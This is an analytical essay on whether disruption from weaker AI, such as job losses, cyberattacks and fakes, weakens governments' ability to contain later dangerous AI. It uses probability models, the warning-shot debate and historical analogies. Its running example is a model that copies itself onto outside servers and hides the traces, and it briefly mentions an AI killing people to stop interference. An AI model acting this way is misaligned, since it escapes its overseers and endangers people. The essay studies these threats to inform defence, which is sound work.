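# Whether disruption from weaker AI leaves institutions less able to respond to dangerous AI

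## The argument and the opposing hope

Artificial intelligence that is too weak to threaten humanity can still put people out of work, break into computer networks and fill the news with convincing fakes. If AI improves gradually, societies will live with these problems for years before anyone builds a system that could cause a global catastrophe. Some researchers fear that those years would leave governments poorer and less trusted, and that they would then handle the dangerous system badly. Others expect the early problems to do some good, because people who have seen what AI can do will pass laws and build defences while there is still time. Gradual progress is usually considered safe because it gives societies time to react, but much could also go wrong during that time.

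### Basic concepts

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" for the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) measured its speed as the time from the first near-human-level AI to either an AI that far exceeds people at almost everything or a world in which AI does almost all productive work. A fast takeoff lasts months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. "Slow" is slightly misleading for a change of that size within a decade, so "gradual" is a better term. In a gradual takeoff, AI progresses without a sudden jump, so people use weaker AI widely for years before dangerous AI exists.

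The main reason to expect a gradual takeoff comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world, because it would bring almost the same economic growth and military capabilities. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described the rival picture in a 2011 debate as a "brain in a box in a basement". In that scenario, a small team has a few deep insights and writes a program that can improve its own code, and within weeks or hours nobody can control it. AI disrupts very little until the end, so the worry about early disruption hardly arises.

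"Weaker AI" here means systems that can disrupt society but cannot by themselves cause a global catastrophe or permanently escape human control. "Dangerous AI" means systems capable enough that their misuse, or people's loss of control over them, could cause a global and irreversible catastrophe. "Weaker" is a relative term. It covers the algorithm that picks the next video on a phone, but also a program that does an accountant's whole job, which is very powerful by any ordinary measure.

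In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) divide the ability to deal with a threat into three parts. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what would help. Coordination capacity is the ability of people, parties and states to agree on a response and keep to it. Implementation capacity is the staff, money, legal powers and working systems needed to carry out the response.

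Suppose a company finds during testing that its new model has begun to copy itself onto outside servers and hide the traces. Responding takes the ability to detect the problem, agree to stop it, and enforce the stop. Detection requires testers with access to the model and enough skill to tell an escape from a software bug, and officials who believe them when the company denies everything. Agreement requires the company to give up revenue and its competitors, some of them abroad, not to train a similar model, since otherwise the halt gives them the lead. Enforcement requires a regulator with the legal power to order a shutdown, engineers who can find the copies, and some way of checking that foreign competitors have halted. A failure at any one of these steps can defeat the response, so a country with superb testers but no legal powers could detect the problem and still be unable to stop it.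 Some shocks would damage all three abilities at once, and Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt give the loss of telecommunications as an example.

They add that an actor under threat usually passes a critical threshold, or point of no return, well before it has lost all its power, and that nobody can normally pinpoint the moment. Here the threshold is the point after which governments can no longer rebuild lost response capacity in time to contain dangerous AI. They mainly discuss threats that weaken a society's ability to respond to those same threats, but they also warn that one threat may lower this ability and let a different one grow out of control, which is the pattern at issue here.

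### Four premises

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. **Disruption.** Weaker AI causes large disruption before dangerous AI exists.
2. **Damage.** The disruption lowers response capacity.
3. **No rebuilding.** Governments and societies do not rebuild the lost capacity before dangerous AI arrives.
4. **Consequence.** The loss changes the outcome: a response that would have contained dangerous AI fails, or comes too late.

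If all four premises hold, disruption from weaker AI is an existential risk factor, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. The premises may hold for one kind of disruption, such as disinformation, and fail for another, such as unemployment.

The disruption premise would be false if AI took off suddenly, or if firms and public agencies adopted it so slowly that offices, elections and power grids were still running much as before when dangerous AI arrived. The order could also reverse in one narrow field if a system able to design a pandemic virus appeared before AI had displaced many workers. Many informed people still expect large disruption. As Guggenheim reported in *AI's economic reckoning*, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel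 laureates, signed a statement in 2026 that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The law firm CMS summarised it as a warning of change so quick that workers, institutions and governments would struggle to respond. But this forecast is about the economy, and a government that struggles to manage the labour market may still be able to inspect a data centre.

The damage premise is harder to test because it requires a comparison with a world in which the disruption did not happen. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a "capability-control gap", which can be simplified to G(t) = A(t) − K(t). A is what AI systems can do at time t, and K is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. G grows whenever A grows faster than K, which can happen even while institutions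 are steadily improving. That is a serious worry, but it differs from the damage premise, which is that disruption pushes K below the path it would otherwise have followed. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is only shorthand.

Evidence against the premise would be a government that, after heavy AI disruption, could detect danger, agree on a response and enforce it at least as well as it could have without the disruption. For example, a legislature might found a larger safety agency because of an AI-driven cyberattack. An agency losing its inspectors to a budget crisis would support the premise. Mixed cases are likely. Mass unemployment might make voters more supportive of regulating AI but reduce the tax revenue that funds regulators.

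The premise that societies will not rebuild in time is false if institutions recover quickly or dangerous AI arrives late. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes on AI policy, argued in *Homeostatic AI Progress* in April 2025 that rapid progress tends to slow itself. Companies that expand very quickly to serve customers lose some of the culture that made them inventive. The supply of advanced chips in any given year depends on decisions made years before, and chips being used to serve customers are unavailable for training the next model. Rapid automation can also provoke a backlash. Leicht compares weaving, where automation came suddenly and violent uprisings followed, with farming, where it came slowly enough for people to move to the towns and find other work. If he is right, the disruption that damages institutions also delays dangerous AI, which gives them more time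 to recover. He grants that readers who expect AI to speed up AI research dramatically will find this unpersuasive.

The consequence premise can fail in two opposite ways because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, a widening gap may leave an adequate margin of safety, while an unchanged gap may already be unsafe. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, may turn out to be easy enough that a weakened government can cope. Or dangerous AI may be more than any institution can handle, even a fully functioning government. The loss of capacity matters only between these extremes, where it would make an otherwise successful response fail. It would also matter little if the response depended on a few dozen engineers and security officials whose work continues regardless of unemployment or polarization. Nobody can observe any of this beforehand, so the evidence has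 to come from other kinds of emergency.

### Who has argued it

By 2020, people on internet forums about AI risk were discussing a version of the argument in which a slow takeoff would make the world very strange before it became dangerous. Mass unemployment might arrive well before superhuman AI, and it has often led to unrest; the example given was the Arab Spring, which some people link to youth unemployment. Institutions might change so much that organisations set up to deal with AI would not survive in a useful form and earlier policies would no longer fit. Another worry was that each year AI grew more capable without a catastrophe would give people another reason to dismiss warnings as alarmist, and that a society dependent on AI would be reluctant to switch it off. Others suggested further ways AI could do damage; the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, pointed to AI persuasion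 tools. The conclusion in 2020 was still that slow takeoff is probably safer overall, but that societies need competent institutions, or luck, to get the benefits.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) includes a more detailed diagram. It traces paths from current AI, through relations between states, companies and citizens and through social media, to two general weaknesses: "diverted resources" and "compromised political decision-making". On one path, recommender systems, the programs that choose what a social-media user sees next, promote content that makes people angry, because it holds their attention. The public becomes more polarized, its elected representatives become less willing to compromise, and the legislature finds it harder to pass laws on any grave problem, including existential risks. On another path, an AI arms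 race between states takes up attention and money, much as some observers think the COVID-19 pandemic drew governments away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. Cyberattacks appear in the diagram only as a source of tension between states.

Most of these paths end in pandemics, nuclear war or climate disaster. Only one short passage covers dangerous AI, and the chief mechanism it describes is rivals in an arms race cutting corners on safety. The arrows on the diagram show that a path is conceivable but not how likely it is, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call any ranking of the paths speculative. They also largely set aside the benefits of AI, though they grant that it could do much to help people devise, coordinate and implement responses to the dangers they face. The diagram therefore cannot settle whether weaker AI does more harm than good to the ability to respond, and they did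 not intend it to.

A third version puts the trouble later, in the period between AI that performs human-level work at scale and superintelligence, meaning AI with superhuman powers of planning, research and invention. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (March 2025), Leicht assumes that this period lasts years. He expects that governments will have to make their most important decisions about superintelligence during those years, in a political environment that human-level AI has already upset.

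Leicht starts with labour politics. AI agents that can replace remote workers would threaten white-collar jobs in every region and affect people who are young, well-off and politically active. The turmoil could produce anything from crackdowns on the technology to social programmes that no state could afford for long. (He has since discussed, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, why even a small amount of AI-driven unemployment could upend national politics.) He then turns to geopolitics. Countries without access to the best AI could fall behind quickly, and a state that expects a rival to become unbeatable may decide to strike first; he cites Japan and Russia in 1904 and Germany in 1914. Finally, slow bureaucracies may fail to keep up. Leicht doubts that a dramatic incident would rescue them, because governments would by then be getting warnings about everything and would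 have trouble telling which ones mattered. Even a shock that did move legislators might come too late for the state to build the capacity to act. He concludes that people should work on protecting the conditions for good policy now and leave specific rules for superintelligence until later.

The three versions predict different failures. In the 2020 version, the typical failure is inertia, as people get used to AI and stop worrying. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe deadlock and distraction. Leicht expects plenty of action, some of it drastic, but fears that much of it will be aimed at the wrong thing. A single political system could suffer from all of these at different times, but they call for different evidence. Many new AI laws would count against a prediction of inertia, but would count against Leicht's only if the laws were good. All three versions rest on mechanisms and historical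 analogies, and none measures a loss of capacity.

### Collapse and lowered defences

A bleaker argument starts from the same disruptions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes it through an abrupt, large-scale event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and interact, making society steadily less able to absorb shocks, until a trigger, possibly a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse.

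Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and household devices have become a way in for attackers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. Social divisions, deepened by years of disinformation, hinder attempts to restore order. Governments are too absorbed in their own emergencies to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

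In that story, the loss of response capacity is one stage in a collapse that the disruptions themselves complete. In the argument with four premises, the disruptions stop well short of collapse but weaken society's defences, and the catastrophe comes from a later system that a healthier society would have contained. In Kasirzadeh's terms, this argument combines the two hypotheses, with a slow accumulation first and a decisive event afterwards.

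The difference affects how much each side has to prove. Kasirzadeh has to show that modern civilization could collapse and never recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the world is now far more interconnected, citing the spread and economic effects of COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but much weaker evidence that societies cannot recover, since they largely did. The argument about lowered defences does not require a permanent collapse, because a law passed two years late might be enough to leave institutions unprepared for dangerous AI. But that argument fails if nobody ever builds dangerous AI, whereas the accumulative hypothesis could still be true.

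### The opposing hope

The opposing hope is that the same early disruption will serve as a warning shot, alerting politicians so that they legislate before it is too late. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an online essay, presents an informal version of this hope as an assumption its author once held but has begun to doubt. There are still serious reasons for the assumption, and they predate the current generation of AI.

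In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that a slow takeoff would spread concern about AI widely through society. They imagined that public support would match or exceed support for work on climate change, because people would see the problem as imminent, and that there would be perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. They also thought researchers' efforts could be several times more valuable during a slow takeoff, because researchers could study something close to advanced AI instead of guessing what form it would take. Shlegeris (2022) adds a commercial motive in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, arguing that in a slow takeoff, alignment problems show up in weaker systems and industry then does research on them.

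Barnett makes the fullest case that the public and politicians will respond too. He objects to what he calls "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the habit in stories about AI risk of having everyone ignore the warnings. In one such story, by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and other incidents follow, yet the news moves on within days as it would after an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, commenting on the story, found this implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills and don't take one as a sign that the next will be far worse, so they would be much more frightened by harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. Barnett's evidence, in November 2023, was a burst of government activity, including a British summit on AI safety and an executive order by President Biden that the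 next administration revoked. He was struck that impressive language models had been enough to make governments act, even though AI had done little harm by then.

From there he expects laws to become stricter and broader as AI becomes more capable, as they have for many earlier technologies. In his view, people plan ahead and often listen to experts, and institutions become better able to respond because the threat grows gradually. When capabilities rise noticeably over years, regulators have time to watch particular models fail and adjust the rules. Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

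Early disruption could give institutions practical experience as well as prompting laws and research. An electricity company that has fought off an AI-driven intrusion has found some of its weak points, practised restoring service by hand, and learned whom to call in an emergency, all of which would still be useful against a stronger attacker. Even the pessimistic argument of 2020 included the possibility that AI would come to be treated like nuclear power, with everyone taking the need for extensive safety measures for granted, perhaps after an accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

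Defenders can also use weaker AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that it can monitor networks and detect intrusions in more data than any human team could read. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt think new tools could radically increase humanity's capacity to respond. Leicht is pessimistic about institutions, but he points out that states have become vastly more capable before, with the rise of the administrative state and of telecommunications. He allows that AI might bring an equally large change, though he thinks it would be hard and might take a while.

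Evidence could count against the hope too. Large shocks might pass without producing lasting laws or agencies, and lessons from weaker systems might not carry over to stronger ones. The size of a shock may also matter. A government could learn lessons from a one-day blackout in one city that it would be unable to apply after a blackout across half a continent. And a society can learn the wrong lesson. Leicht's example in *Against Wake-Up Calls* is the Maginot Line. France stepped up work on these fortifications along its German border in response to German aggression in the 1930s, but in 1940 the German army went around them through the Ardennes.

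Barnett accepts much of this. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with bipartisan support. Its ban on bypassing copy protection applied even when nobody infringed a copyright, and some critics think it discouraged cryptography research and left computer systems less secure. Barnett and Leicht both expect a strong political reaction to AI. Leicht thinks disruption will make that reaction hard to steer, while Barnett thinks governments will mostly adopt reasonable rules. Barnett worries more about hasty drafting than about public indifference.

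## How much a loss of capacity adds to the danger

A shock can alarm a government and weaken it at the same time. Whether it helps or hurts overall depends on how much the government gains or loses in different abilities, and how long each change lasts. Nobody has the data to work this out for AI, but a calculation with invented numbers can show which quantities matter most.

### Risk factors and layers of defence

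In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined an existential risk factor by its effect on the total probability of an existential catastrophe. Let X be an existential catastrophe within some period, such as this century, and let f be the amount of the risk factor in the world. The factor's contribution to the danger is then

Pr(X | f at its present level) − Pr(X | f at its lowest achievable level).

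The danger a risk factor adds is how far the total risk would fall if people removed as much of the factor as they could. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen paraphrase Ord's definition of a risk factor to explicitly include anything that reduces humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe. Ord calls something that lowers the risk a security factor. A cyberattack could be a risk factor, while an agency that a legislature founds in response could be a security factor.

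The subtraction puts risk factors on the same scale as direct risks. *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), reports Ord's estimate that great-power war adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next century, which is more than all natural risks combined. He put the risk from AI at 10%, multiplying a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Disruption from weaker AI would mainly affect the 20%. Ord didn't estimate its contribution, but if it accounted for five of those 20 points, removing it would cut the risk from AI by 2.5 percentage points, to 7.5%.

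Any figure for how much a loss of capacity adds to the danger would be hard to defend. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a red-teaming programme, objects that forecasters of unprecedented events get almost no feedback, and that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. The four could not agree on whether unreliable probabilities are better than none. These objections apply more to Ord's estimates than to his formula, which only specifies what to compare.

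Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, explain where a risk factor does its damage. To cause extinction, a threat has to get past three layers of defence. Prevention keeps the catastrophe from happening at all, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild after a global catastrophe. They write c for the probability that the threat gets past prevention, g for the probability that it then gets past response, and e for the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

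p = c × g × e.

Halving any one of these probabilities halves p, so they advise working on whichever is easiest to halve and, with a large enough budget, on all three. A risk factor can weaken every layer at once, which raises all three probabilities. If a shock made each probability a fifth larger, p would rise by 73%.

"Response" has a narrower meaning here than in "response capacity", which also covers prevention, such as a government forbidding a dangerous training run. Prevention probably matters most for AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering as a "leverage" risk, meaning that the damage becomes enormous in very few steps and leaves few opportunities to intervene. Resilience may not help much either. People in remote places might escape a pandemic, but they would be less safe from an AI that was looking for them.

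### A worked example

In the earlier example, a company's new model has begun to copy itself onto outside servers. The numbers that follow are invented. If noticing the problem, agreeing on a response and carrying it out each succeed with probability 0.8, the response works 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. If disruption lowers each probability to 0.7, the response works 34% of the time. A ten-point loss might be hard to see in any one agency, but three such losses together lower the chance of a successful response by 17 points.

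Some hope that disruption will instead make people more alert, so the last two rows of the table raise noticing to 0.95 and vary the damage to the other two steps.

| | Noticing | Agreeing | Carrying out | Response works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before disruption | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 51% |
| All three damaged | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 34% |
| Better noticing, more damage elsewhere | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 47% |
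| Better noticing, less damage elsewhere | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 53% |

The third row is a net loss and the fourth a small gain. The break-even point comes when agreeing and carrying out are each at about 0.73. If both were at 0.7, even perfect noticing would bring the total to only 49%.

The result depends heavily on how alert people were initially. If the probability of noticing the danger had started at 0.4, the response would have worked only 26% of the time before the disruption, and the 47% in the third row would be a large improvement. Warning shots therefore help most when a government would otherwise have missed the danger. This is a small problem for optimists such as Barnett, who expect governments to be attentive anyway, because an attentive government gains less from a warning.

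To apply Ord's formula, suppose a system has a one-in-five chance of appearing that will cause an existential catastrophe unless the response works. The risk of catastrophe is then about 10% if the response works 51% of the time and about 13% if it works 34% of the time, so the disruption adds a little over three percentage points.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Otherwise, three steps that each have a 70% chance of success could all succeed as little as 10% of the time, if their failures never coincide, or as much as 70% of the time, if their failures always coincide. A common cause of failure, such as a long blackout, moves the figure towards 70%, because the response fails whether one step fails or all three do.

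Backups add less protection when the same cause can make them fail together. Suppose two agencies could each stop the system alone, and each fails 30% of the time. Both fail 9% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 30% if they always fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same AI model. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that shared models and infrastructure can produce correlated failures, and that the same institutions may support both prevention and recovery. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out interactions between the layers, such as when traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

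One ability can also affect another. A frightening and well-documented incident might help people agree on a response as well as notice the danger. If the chance of noticing is 0.95, the chance of agreeing returns to 0.8 and the chance of carrying out the response stays at 0.7, the response works 53% of the time, which narrowly supports the hope. But if the parties spend the following year blaming each other for the incident, the chance of agreeing could fall well below 0.7.

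### Timing

The harm from a shock depends on how soon the next threat follows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra planes there. The congestion forced planes to taxi and take off along the same route, which left the airport vulnerable, but only until the congestion cleared.

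Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shock lowers each of the three probabilities by 20 points, and that institutions recover half of the remaining loss every two years. The loss is then 10 points after two years and 5 after four. If dangerous AI arrives immediately after the shock, each step succeeds with probability 0.6 and the response works 22% of the time. The response works 34% of the time if dangerous AI arrives two years after the shock, and 50% of the time if it arrives ten years after.

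With a shock every year, institutions repair less than a third of the damage before the next one. The deficit just after each shock rises from 20 points to 34, then 44, then 51. It levels off when a year's recovery cancels a new shock, at 20 ÷ (1 − 2^(−1/2)), or about 68 points. Even just before each new shock, when the deficit is smallest, it is then 48 points and the response works about 3% of the time. Governments that came through the COVID-19 pandemic are in far better condition than that, so real shocks must be smaller or rarer, or institutions must recover from them faster. If the same shock came every two years, the peak deficit would level off at 40 points, and if it came every four years, at 27.

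The time between a shock and the arrival of dangerous AI matters as much as the size of the shock. In this model, doubling a shock's size does as much harm as delaying it by two years. A 40-point shock four years before dangerous AI leaves a deficit of 10 points, and so does a 20-point shock two years before. A 10-point shock six months before leaves a deficit of about 8 points, whereas a 60-point shock eight years before leaves fewer than 4. Measures that speed recovery could therefore help about as much as measures that reduce the shocks.

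So far, the model leaves out learning, so institutions return at best to where they started. Suppose institutions also learn from each yearly shock, and each lesson permanently adds five points to their capacity. The net deficit just after each shock then peaks at 31 points, at the fourth and fifth shocks, before shrinking and becoming a surplus by the fourteenth. On these numbers, the disruption leaves institutions less able to respond if dangerous AI arrives in year five, but more able if it arrives in year fifteen. The real pattern could be worse, since AI keeps improving and later shocks may be larger than the ones institutions learned from.

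### Spirals and separate shocks

Recovery may also fail altogether. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt describe a "disempowerment spiral", in which an ongoing threat reduces an actor's ability to respond to it, so further losses become harder to prevent. One of their examples is a city that gradually falls under the control of organised crime as criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police.

Early in a spiral, the actor can still recover, but past the critical threshold it needs outside help. A cult member, for example, may become too isolated and dependent to leave. A single threat can have several thresholds. A pandemic may have one past which nobody can limit the spread, another past which economic development is permanently set back, and another past which key institutions are lost.

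Weaker AI would set off a spiral only if lost capacity led to enough further disruption. Suppose institutions first lose 10 points of capacity, and each loss causes disruption that leads to another loss k times as large. If k is 0.5, the losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which add up to 20 points. If k is 1 or more, each loss is at least as large as the one before, and the losses continue until no capacity is left or something else stops them.

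Loops with some positive k are easy to think of. An electricity company that spends its security budget cleaning up after one intrusion has less money to prevent the next. A legislature that recommender systems have helped to polarize will find it harder to regulate them. Technology companies can also use their position to resist regulation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a dispute in 2021, when the Australian government proposed to make platforms pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Despite this pressure, the government still had enough power to reach an agreement with the companies, which one would not expect in a spiral.

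Job losses are less obviously self-reinforcing. If a government collects less tax because AI has displaced workers, the lost revenue does not automatically speed up automation, and angry voters may push the government to slow it down.

A series of separate shocks can look like a spiral because better AI keeps causing new trouble. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, institutions in a true spiral would keep deteriorating, while those hit by separate shocks would start to recover. By this test, disruption from weaker AI looks more like a series of shocks with some weak loops. The loops are probably strongest where AI damages the same ability that governments need to control it, as with the polarized legislature. These are judgements, since nobody has estimated k for any of these loops. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt say they lack "a tight argument" that most existential risks involve spirals.

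Even a temporary loss of capacity adds to the danger if dangerous AI arrives before institutions recover. The effect is similar to that of untreated HIV, which Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt note leaves people to die of infections that would otherwise have been minor. The argument about lowered defences therefore does not need a spiral of worsening disruption, although Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis probably does, because it requires the disruptions to cause the collapse themselves.

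Without a spiral, the critical threshold depends on how long institutions have to recover before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose they could contain dangerous AI with a capacity deficit of up to 10 points, but the deficit is now 40. If it halves every two years, they need four years to reach 10. If dangerous AI is three years away, they have already passed the threshold, even though nothing has collapsed and their capacity is growing every month.

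### When lost capacity matters less

A government can use the same engineers, money and legal powers to restrain dangerous AI or to build it sooner, so a disrupted government might race less. In the worked example, there was a 20% chance that a system would appear that only a successful response could contain. If weakened states funded fewer reckless projects and that chance fell to 15%, the total risk would stay at about 10%, even if the response worked only 34% of the time.

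The forum writer poppinfresh (2022) faced a similar problem in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. Tension between great powers can make cooperation harder and speed up work on dangerous weapons. But it may also lead states to develop better defences, and countries in a divided world are less likely to all adopt the same bad policy. The model quantifies several ways a war could lead to catastrophe, but it leaves out the net effect of tension because poppinfresh was too uncertain about it.

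The objection that disruption would also slow an AI race is strongest for implementation capacity, which is useful both for running a race and for stopping one. It is much weaker for the ability of rival states to reach agreements with each other, which they need to stop a race but not to run one. It is also unclear whether disruption would slow a race, because private companies build most of the leading systems, and a government that is short of money and afraid of a rival may see AI as the solution to both problems.

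The damage would also hardly matter if dangerous AI were so powerful that the response worked 2% of the time with healthy institutions and 1% with damaged ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue similarly that once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, a global catastrophe is very likely whatever anyone does, so they would spend the money on prevention and resilience rather than response. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt guess that the best reply to their own argument is that humanity may not have enough power even now, because it cannot see the big threats coming or cannot coordinate against them.

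Uncertainty about whether institutions could contain dangerous AI lowers the expected loss but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose three cases are equally likely: nobody could contain dangerous AI, even damaged institutions could contain it, or the worked example is about right. The loss is zero in the first two cases, so the expected loss is a third of the example's 17 points, or nearly six points.

The objection also applies mainly to a system that already exists. Even if no government could defeat a dangerous AI once it was built, an agreement not to build it would protect people. Governments would therefore need to keep their capacity to agree on such a ban and enforce it.

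## Competition for the attention of governments

Disruption can make a government less able to respond to dangerous AI just by keeping people busy. Ministers have limited hours, legislatures have time for only so many bills, and few civil servants know enough about AI to advise on it. If job losses, cyberattacks and fake videos take up their time, preparation for dangerous AI has to wait.

### How urgent work displaces preparation

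Suppose a government has a small AI team, and several of its members are writing a plan for stopping a dangerous training run. A week before an election, a fake video of a party leader spreads online. The minister has to answer questions about it in parliament the next day, so the team stops work on the plan to write a briefing, then spends three months on a bill against fake videos. The plan has no deadline, and hardly anybody outside the team knows it has been delayed. Soon after the bill passes, criminals use AI to break into a hospital network, and the minister needs the same people again. Nobody decides to abandon the plan. Each delay is reasonable by itself, because the video and the break-in have already happened, whereas the dangerous training run may be years away or never happen.

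Elections push politicians in the same direction. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021) quotes researchers who compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. Preparing for dangerous AI may win even fewer votes, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, whereas people in a river town have usually seen a flood.

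A government may also receive more warnings than it can examine, and Leicht fears that it will therefore miss the important one. Suppose an office can properly investigate ten warnings a month, and only one of the warnings it receives matters. If it receives ten, it will investigate the one that matters. If it receives 100 and cannot tell them apart, the chance that it investigates that one falls to 10%. If staff could dismiss half of the false alarms at a glance, the chance would rise only to about 20%.

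Publicity is a poor guide to which warnings to investigate. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht points out that near misses rarely make national news. A company that catches a dangerous model before release may therefore get less notice than a fake video that causes a brief stock market panic. He considers fake videos fairly easy to deal with, but expects them to make headlines first. Politicians might respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack long before anyone learns that AI was involved. They would then tighten network security against what looked like unusually skilled hackers, and do nothing about the AI models. Leicht also thinks the first big shock will have the most influence, because by the second one politicians will already have taken sides and drafted laws.

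*The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay, claims that this is already happening. It says Anthropic's model Fable 5 briefly got policymakers' attention, but that they are still worried about the wrong risks. The writer runs a think tank that tries to change policymakers' minds, and advises readers to discount the claim for that reason.

### Disaster relief and the evening news

Researchers have measured this kind of crowding out in American aid to the victims of foreign disasters. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) begins with two storms in India. The first killed 250 people and affected 40,000. American television networks reported it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, making the victims eligible for relief. The second storm, about a year later in May 1999, killed 278 people and also affected 40,000.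 On the same day, a month after the Columbine school massacre, a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no relief from the US government.

Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. The US relief office responded to 19% of them. Worse disasters attract both reporters and aid, so to isolate the effect of coverage on aid, they looked for things that affect news coverage but have nothing to do with how much help the victims need. They used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", which is the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

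The chance of relief was about five or six percentage points lower during the Olympics, a large drop from 19%. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. A disaster had to kill about six times as many people when news pressure was highest as when news pressure was lowest.

Eisensee and Strömberg argue that these results arise because officials respond to what the public sees on television, and other stories push disasters off the air. They reject the explanation that busy officials overlook disasters. The effect of the Olympics was just as strong after they removed the four Games that had caused political trouble and might really have distracted policymakers. The pattern also looked similar after they removed the one-third of each year's disasters that coincided with the most other news, though those estimates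 were less precise. It is hard to see why officials would be more generous when the news is dull unless the news itself affects their decisions.

The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of news coverage than about competition for ministers' time. It suggests that a warning about dangerous AI would put less pressure on a government if it came out during a week of blackouts or mass redundancies. Coverage mattered most in borderline cases. It raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points for disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, but probably by no more than 16 on average across all disasters. The victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have received aid whatever else was on television. An AI system that was visibly killing people would get attention too, but a disputed laboratory test result looks more like one of the borderline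 disasters.

The decision to send relief was also unusually small and quick. One ambassador could make it, and in the years studied it initially released no more than $25,000. Governments would argue for months about a law to halt AI training, with companies lobbying them throughout, so two weeks of sport would hardly affect the outcome, but years of continuous disruption might.

### Britain's preparations for a no-deal Brexit

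Britain is a closer parallel, because the competition there was for staff and meetings. In October 2016 the government simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 lessons. It set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on them by 2018. But from 2018 officials also had to prepare, under Operation Yellowhammer, for the possibility that the country would leave the European Union without an agreement.

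According to the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which coordinated emergency planning in the Cabinet Office, assigned 56 of its 94 full-time-equivalent staff to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. In January 2019 it paused all other work except a few essential activities. Reed's BBC article *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic* found that Department of Health officials slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 pieces of pandemic work, including plans to prepare care homes for severe influenza. The readiness board did not meet for a year.

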